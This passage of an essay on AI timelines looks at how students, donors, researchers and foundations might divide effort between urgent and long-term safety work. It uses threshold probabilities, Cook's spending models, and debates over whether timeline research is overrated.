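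One reader of the essay doubted that the community was hedging well against AGI arriving early. This reader argued that too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to delay AGI, even though a short timeline makes it less likely that anyone will solve alignment in time. If that is right, a community can have most of its people on work that sounds urgent and still be unprepared, because the work would take longer than the time available.

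Another reader accepted broad forecasts but thought most people should focus on early dates anyway. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They also thought that plans for early dates are easier to aim, because less will have changed, and that people think more clearly about events that feel close. With a 50% chance and the same double weight, the example puts 67 people on early work. So Ord and this reader could agree about how to divide effort and still recommend very different divisions, mostly because their probabilities differ. (They also forecast slightly different events.)

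Getting the probability wrong can waste a lot of effort. If 67 people do early work and Ord's 20% is right, one more person would do four times as much good in late work as in early work. The example exaggerates this waste by counting early work as worthless if AGI is late, when much of it would probably still be useful.

Ord's case for late dates relies on projects that compound. He and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples were chosen after they had succeeded, and most new organisations and fields never grow that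 large.

But a slow project doesn't have to do nearly that well to be worthwhile. In his August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord guesses that the risk of being too late reduces the value of a five-year project by 20%, or perhaps as much as 50%, so one that was more than twice as good as the alternative before that reduction is still better after it. He adds that people fear feeling like a "chump" after spending years on a project that AI makes obsolete, but says this feeling wouldn't show they had chosen badly.

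If AGI arrives late, it would also arrive in a different world. For example, if high unemployment has made voters angry about AI by 2035, projects that look hopeless in 2026 could succeed. Ord says that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if AGI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to build if it is ten years away. For the same reason, he warns against sacrificing principles to appeal to whichever company or president is in charge now, and against making public claims that would discredit the people who made them if AGI came late.

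### One forecast, three people

Ord thinks governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise. A community should divide its effort mainly because it can use up the good opportunities of any one kind, and one person's work is too small to do that. Someone who splits every week evenly between a PhD and urgent experiments will also probably do both badly.

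In this example, a student, a donor with $100,000 and an experienced researcher all put the probability that AGI arrives within five years at p. Each can do urgent work, which helps if AGI arrives within that time, or long-term work, which helps if it arrives later. For each person, r is the value of their urgent work if AGI arrives early divided by the value of their long-term work if it arrives late. Urgent work is the better choice when p is above 1/(1 + r). The values of r below are illustrative.

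| Person | Urgent work | Long-term work | r | Urgent work is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Helping on someone else's project | Completing a PhD | 0.2 | 83% |
| Donor | Paying a researcher who can start now | Paying for a new institute | 1.5 | 40% |
| Experienced researcher | Testing methods on current models | Founding a research field | 5 | 17% |

At Ord's 20%, the researcher should do urgent work while the student and the donor prepare for later dates. At 50%, the donor should switch to urgent work too, while the other two keep their plans. All three can have sensible reasons for their plans without disagreeing about AI.

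Age matters here mainly because of the skills and position that usually come with it. A student who already writes good research code for a safety team might have r = 2, and a senior researcher in a field unrelated to AI might have r = 0.2. Position can matter more than age or skill. A government adviser may be able to influence a decision this winter but have no influence after the next election. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes three scenarios in a conversation with Qureshi, a host there, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and contrasts a recent graduate with a senior government official.

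A large foundation resembles the community more than the small donor, because it can use up the best opportunities of one kind by itself. With r = 1.5 and Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research spending, it should put about 20% of its money into urgent work if p is 20%, and about 64% if p is 50%. The foundation moves money gradually as p rises, rather than moving everything once p passes 40% as the small donor does.

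Specialisation works only if somebody tracks how many people are doing each kind of work. Suppose 90 of the community's 100 people are experienced researchers and they all follow the table at p = 20%. At least 90 people then do urgent work because most members are experienced researchers, even though the best number is far lower. Past a certain point, more researchers on urgent work would lower r for each of them, but they can notice this only if they know what the others are doing.

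Ord addresses funders, career advisers and movement builders separately because their advice and money can change the total. A reader of Delaney's list suggested a grid with kinds of work as rows, arrival dates as columns, and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Delaney's own examples would fill some of the cells. He thinks policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, American government policy on nearly all timelines, and policy in China or in middle powers only on medium and longer ones. The grid would be crude, but it could show which cells have high leverage and hardly anyone working in them.

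### What a change of forecast gains

A better forecast has no value to someone who would make the same choice regardless. The student in the table would choose the PhD at both 20% and 70%, so spending a year narrowing the forecast to somewhere in that range would be a waste. The foundation would adjust its spending after any change in the forecast, but small adjustments gain it little. If its probability of early arrival rises from 20% to 30%, moving its money to match raises the expected value by about 1%. If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, the gain is about 10%.

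Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, asked the same thing of the spending model described earlier. He took two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one from Metaculus with a median of 2039, and imagined a funder who gives the short forecast a probability p and later changes it to q. Write s_p for the best spending schedule at the old belief and s_q for the best one at the new belief. U_q(s) is the chance that AGI goes well under schedule s, discounted and judged by the new belief. The gain from changing the plan is

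$$\frac{U_q(s_q)}{U_q(s_p)} - 1$$

We have to evaluate both schedules under the same belief. Otherwise, the calculation would mix the gain from a better plan with the change in the chance of success due to good or bad news about AGI. A funder who learns that AGI is close may think success is less likely than before and still gain a lot by changing plans. The gain can't be negative, since s_q is by definition the best schedule for someone who believes q.

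In Cook's summary, going from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changing the schedule to match, gained about 40%, while the reverse gained about 20%. His examples, both for a problem of medium difficulty, give 35% and 20% in the main model, and 45% and 18% in the alternative model, where the community draws on its capacity instead of its money. Changing p by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing, and even moving it from 40% to 60% gained very little.

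Cook isn't consistent about which mistake is worse. In his summary, he says that people who wrongly trusted the medium forecast gain more from correcting their mistake. In his discussion of the full results, he says that the greater gains go to people who were very confident in the short forecast, and that these gains are greatest when the problem is hard. Difficulty may explain part of the conflict, but he makes the general claim for both models. It is safer to conclude that being very confident in the wrong forecast is harmful, whichever forecast it is. Cook was less sure of these results than of his earlier ones on spending.

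The 40% gain also applies only if the funder changes their mind, so the gain they should expect before doing any research is smaller. Suppose a funder gives the short forecast a 5% chance. If they reason consistently, they can't expect research to raise that number on average, or they would have raised it already. The chance that research takes them to 95% is therefore at most about 5.3% (0.05 ÷ 0.95), and the expected gain from that change is only about 2%. Someone who starts at 60% and could easily end up at 20% or 80% is much more likely to learn something, although they would gain less from each change. Cook therefore expected work on timelines to be most useful for people whose beliefs could easily move.

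Forecasting also takes time away from other work. Cook sketched a toy model of this tradeoff and told readers to take it with a massive grain of salt. In the model, someone stops working to think about timelines, then works more effectively until AGI arrives. If AGI is ten years away and the new plan is 20% better, they can spend up to 20 months thinking without reducing their total output. If the new plan is 1% better, the limit is about five weeks. Few people need 20 months to read the existing forecasts, so for someone choosing a career, a few weeks of reading is probably worthwhile, but a year of original forecasting probably isn't.

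Cook's two forecasts still look surprisingly reasonable. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. But in 2022 even the short forecast left a funder more than four years to change its spending, and now it leaves about one. Cook also noted that funders were then spending too little under either forecast, so most of them could have improved their plans without deciding which forecast was right. Funders have since sped up their spending a great deal, so the date may matter more to their next decision than it did in 2022.

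### Is timeline research overrated?

Some people who work on AI think the field already spends too much time on timelines. Brundage (2022) argued this in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, while working on policy at OpenAI. He accepted that early surveys and reports had been useful for showing that many experts considered AGI this century plausible. But he thought that work was largely done, and that slightly better versions of it were unlikely to persuade people it hadn't convinced.

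More importantly, he argued that most of the right actions don't depend on the timeline. The difference between one year and a hundred matters, but anywhere within a more reasonable range, people should improve risk assessment, start serious regulation, get competent people into companies and governments, and do basic safety research. He had also found accurate forecasts to be of limited help. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but this "didn't help us prepare *that* much". Somebody still had to examine each system when it appeared and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

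Several commenters gave examples of decisions that do depend on when AGI arrives. One safety researcher would try to scale up the best existing methods if AGI were five years away, look for new concepts if it were ten, and turn to mentoring and field-building if it were twenty. The researcher thought proportional differences mattered most, so the difference between five and ten years would change the plan, while the difference between twenty and twenty-five would hardly affect it. The researcher guessed that 25–50% of safety researchers would find better timeline forecasts similarly useful.

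A commenter involved in community building reported saying something like "Ugh, as usual, it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week. In this commenter's view, short timelines favour finding very promising technical researchers, medium timelines favour building up the policy field, and long timelines favour broad outreach about the long-term future. This is close to Christiano's 2011 choice, and the calculations in the previous section give much the same result.

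A third commenter pointed to expensive projects, where doubling the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles what it is worth paying for a safeguard that has to be ready by then. Brundage agreed that whether to fund a preferred AI company could depend on the date of AGI. He said that if he rewrote the post, he would probably mention such funding as a prominent counterexample, along with technical research agendas.

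He seems to have been mostly right about regulation and mostly wrong about careers and grants, where people must choose between options that take different amounts of time. He said that historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline work would count against him. 80,000 Hours' shift in 2025 may be one such case, since its main reason was that companies might build AGI by 2030. It is hard to know how much of that belief came from timeline research and how much from watching models improve.

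Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argued that for at least two years people had known enough to act. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI. In her view, a plan that every new forecast can upset was probably too fragile to start with. She had seen people give up projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse.

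To illustrate her complaint, suppose a campaign achieves one unit of good in its first year, two in its second and three in its third. An organiser who hears that AGI may be two years away drops the campaign, spends three months searching, and finds a project that achieves one unit a year. If AGI does arrive after two years, the new project will have achieved 1.75 units, while the campaign would have achieved three. The organiser treated the campaign as worthless unless it reached its peak, even though it would have done some good before then.

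tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median, but strongly disagreed that they already know what they need to know. In his reply to Elmore he listed decisions that still depend on when the most important choices about AI will be made. If the current American administration will make them, advocates need a political strategy that suits it, and that includes PauseAI. If the decision-makers will still remember what people said in 2025, public communication gains value compared with research and capacity-building. The date also affects whether to go to graduate school, when philanthropists should spend, and whether research on today's models will apply to the ones that matter.

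Elmore accepted that not everyone knows enough yet, but she thought forecasts were a poor way to teach them because forecasts cause panic and quibbling about numbers. Another commenter said that a pause campaign needs dates too, for example to decide how fast to spend its money and what to prepare before a warning shot. Someone also raised Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore thought trying to time a campaign that way was too clever, and she expected influence to grow with use.

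tlevin's list is mostly persuasive, but it justifies less forecasting than it may appear to. An advocate who wants to influence one American party needs to know roughly how likely the big decisions are to come before January 2029, when the next president takes office. The difference between a 45% and a 50% probability hardly matters to them. Elmore and Brundage are right that much discussion of timelines concerns differences of that size.

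### Which news should change a plan

Expert opinion moved in both directions within a year. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a piece for 80,000 Hours, recording a video on why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said they were "rocking the profession". A student who left a PhD when opinion shifted one way and applied for a new one when it shifted back would have lost a year or more to news that largely cancelled out.

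In his reply to Elmore, Todd advised against changing plans from month to month, and thought many people should build influence for the 2030s even though that influence might come too late. He estimated that investing in skills, organisations or movements could multiply a person's leverage about tenfold. He gave no evidence for that number, and a gain that large is probably out of reach for most people. But he also thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider their plans, and that this change had made general movement building less attractive than direct work on AI.

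News about AI should change a plan when it moves the probability past the point where another option becomes better. A new model that beats its predecessor on a benchmark rarely does that, because anyone with a sensible forecast already expected better models. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress is more likely to, since it surprised even Lifland and colleagues. If it raised the probability for the donor in the table from 30% to 50%, the donor should switch to urgent work. The student's plan shouldn't change, and the researcher was already doing urgent work. If ten people shorten their forecasts after reading that estimate, their updates reflect a single piece of evidence, and averaging their opinions would count it ten times.

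The direction of AI research can matter as much as its speed. Early in 2025, one writer argued that several months of news had made many strategies obsolete, and advised safety researchers to get jobs at leading AI companies, partly because those companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves. A reader replied that the past year suggested the opposite, since openly available models had moved closer to the best ones and researchers inside the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research. Their disagreement about the same period affected where a researcher should work, whether AGI was three years away or ten.

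Many of the most useful updates are about a person's own situation rather than AGI. A student who gets an offer from a safety team has learned that their urgent work is worth more than they assumed, and an organiser whose first twenty recruits have all left the field has new evidence about k. People can check such facts far more easily than they can forecast AGI, and for anyone near a threshold, these facts can easily matter more.

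Plans that are easy to reverse require less forecasting. A donor who gives quarterly loses little by waiting for new evidence, whereas someone about to start a five-year PhD should examine the forecasts carefully beforehand, and perhaps again when there is a natural point to leave. Between those points, the student might do better to spend the time reading about their subject than following forecasts.
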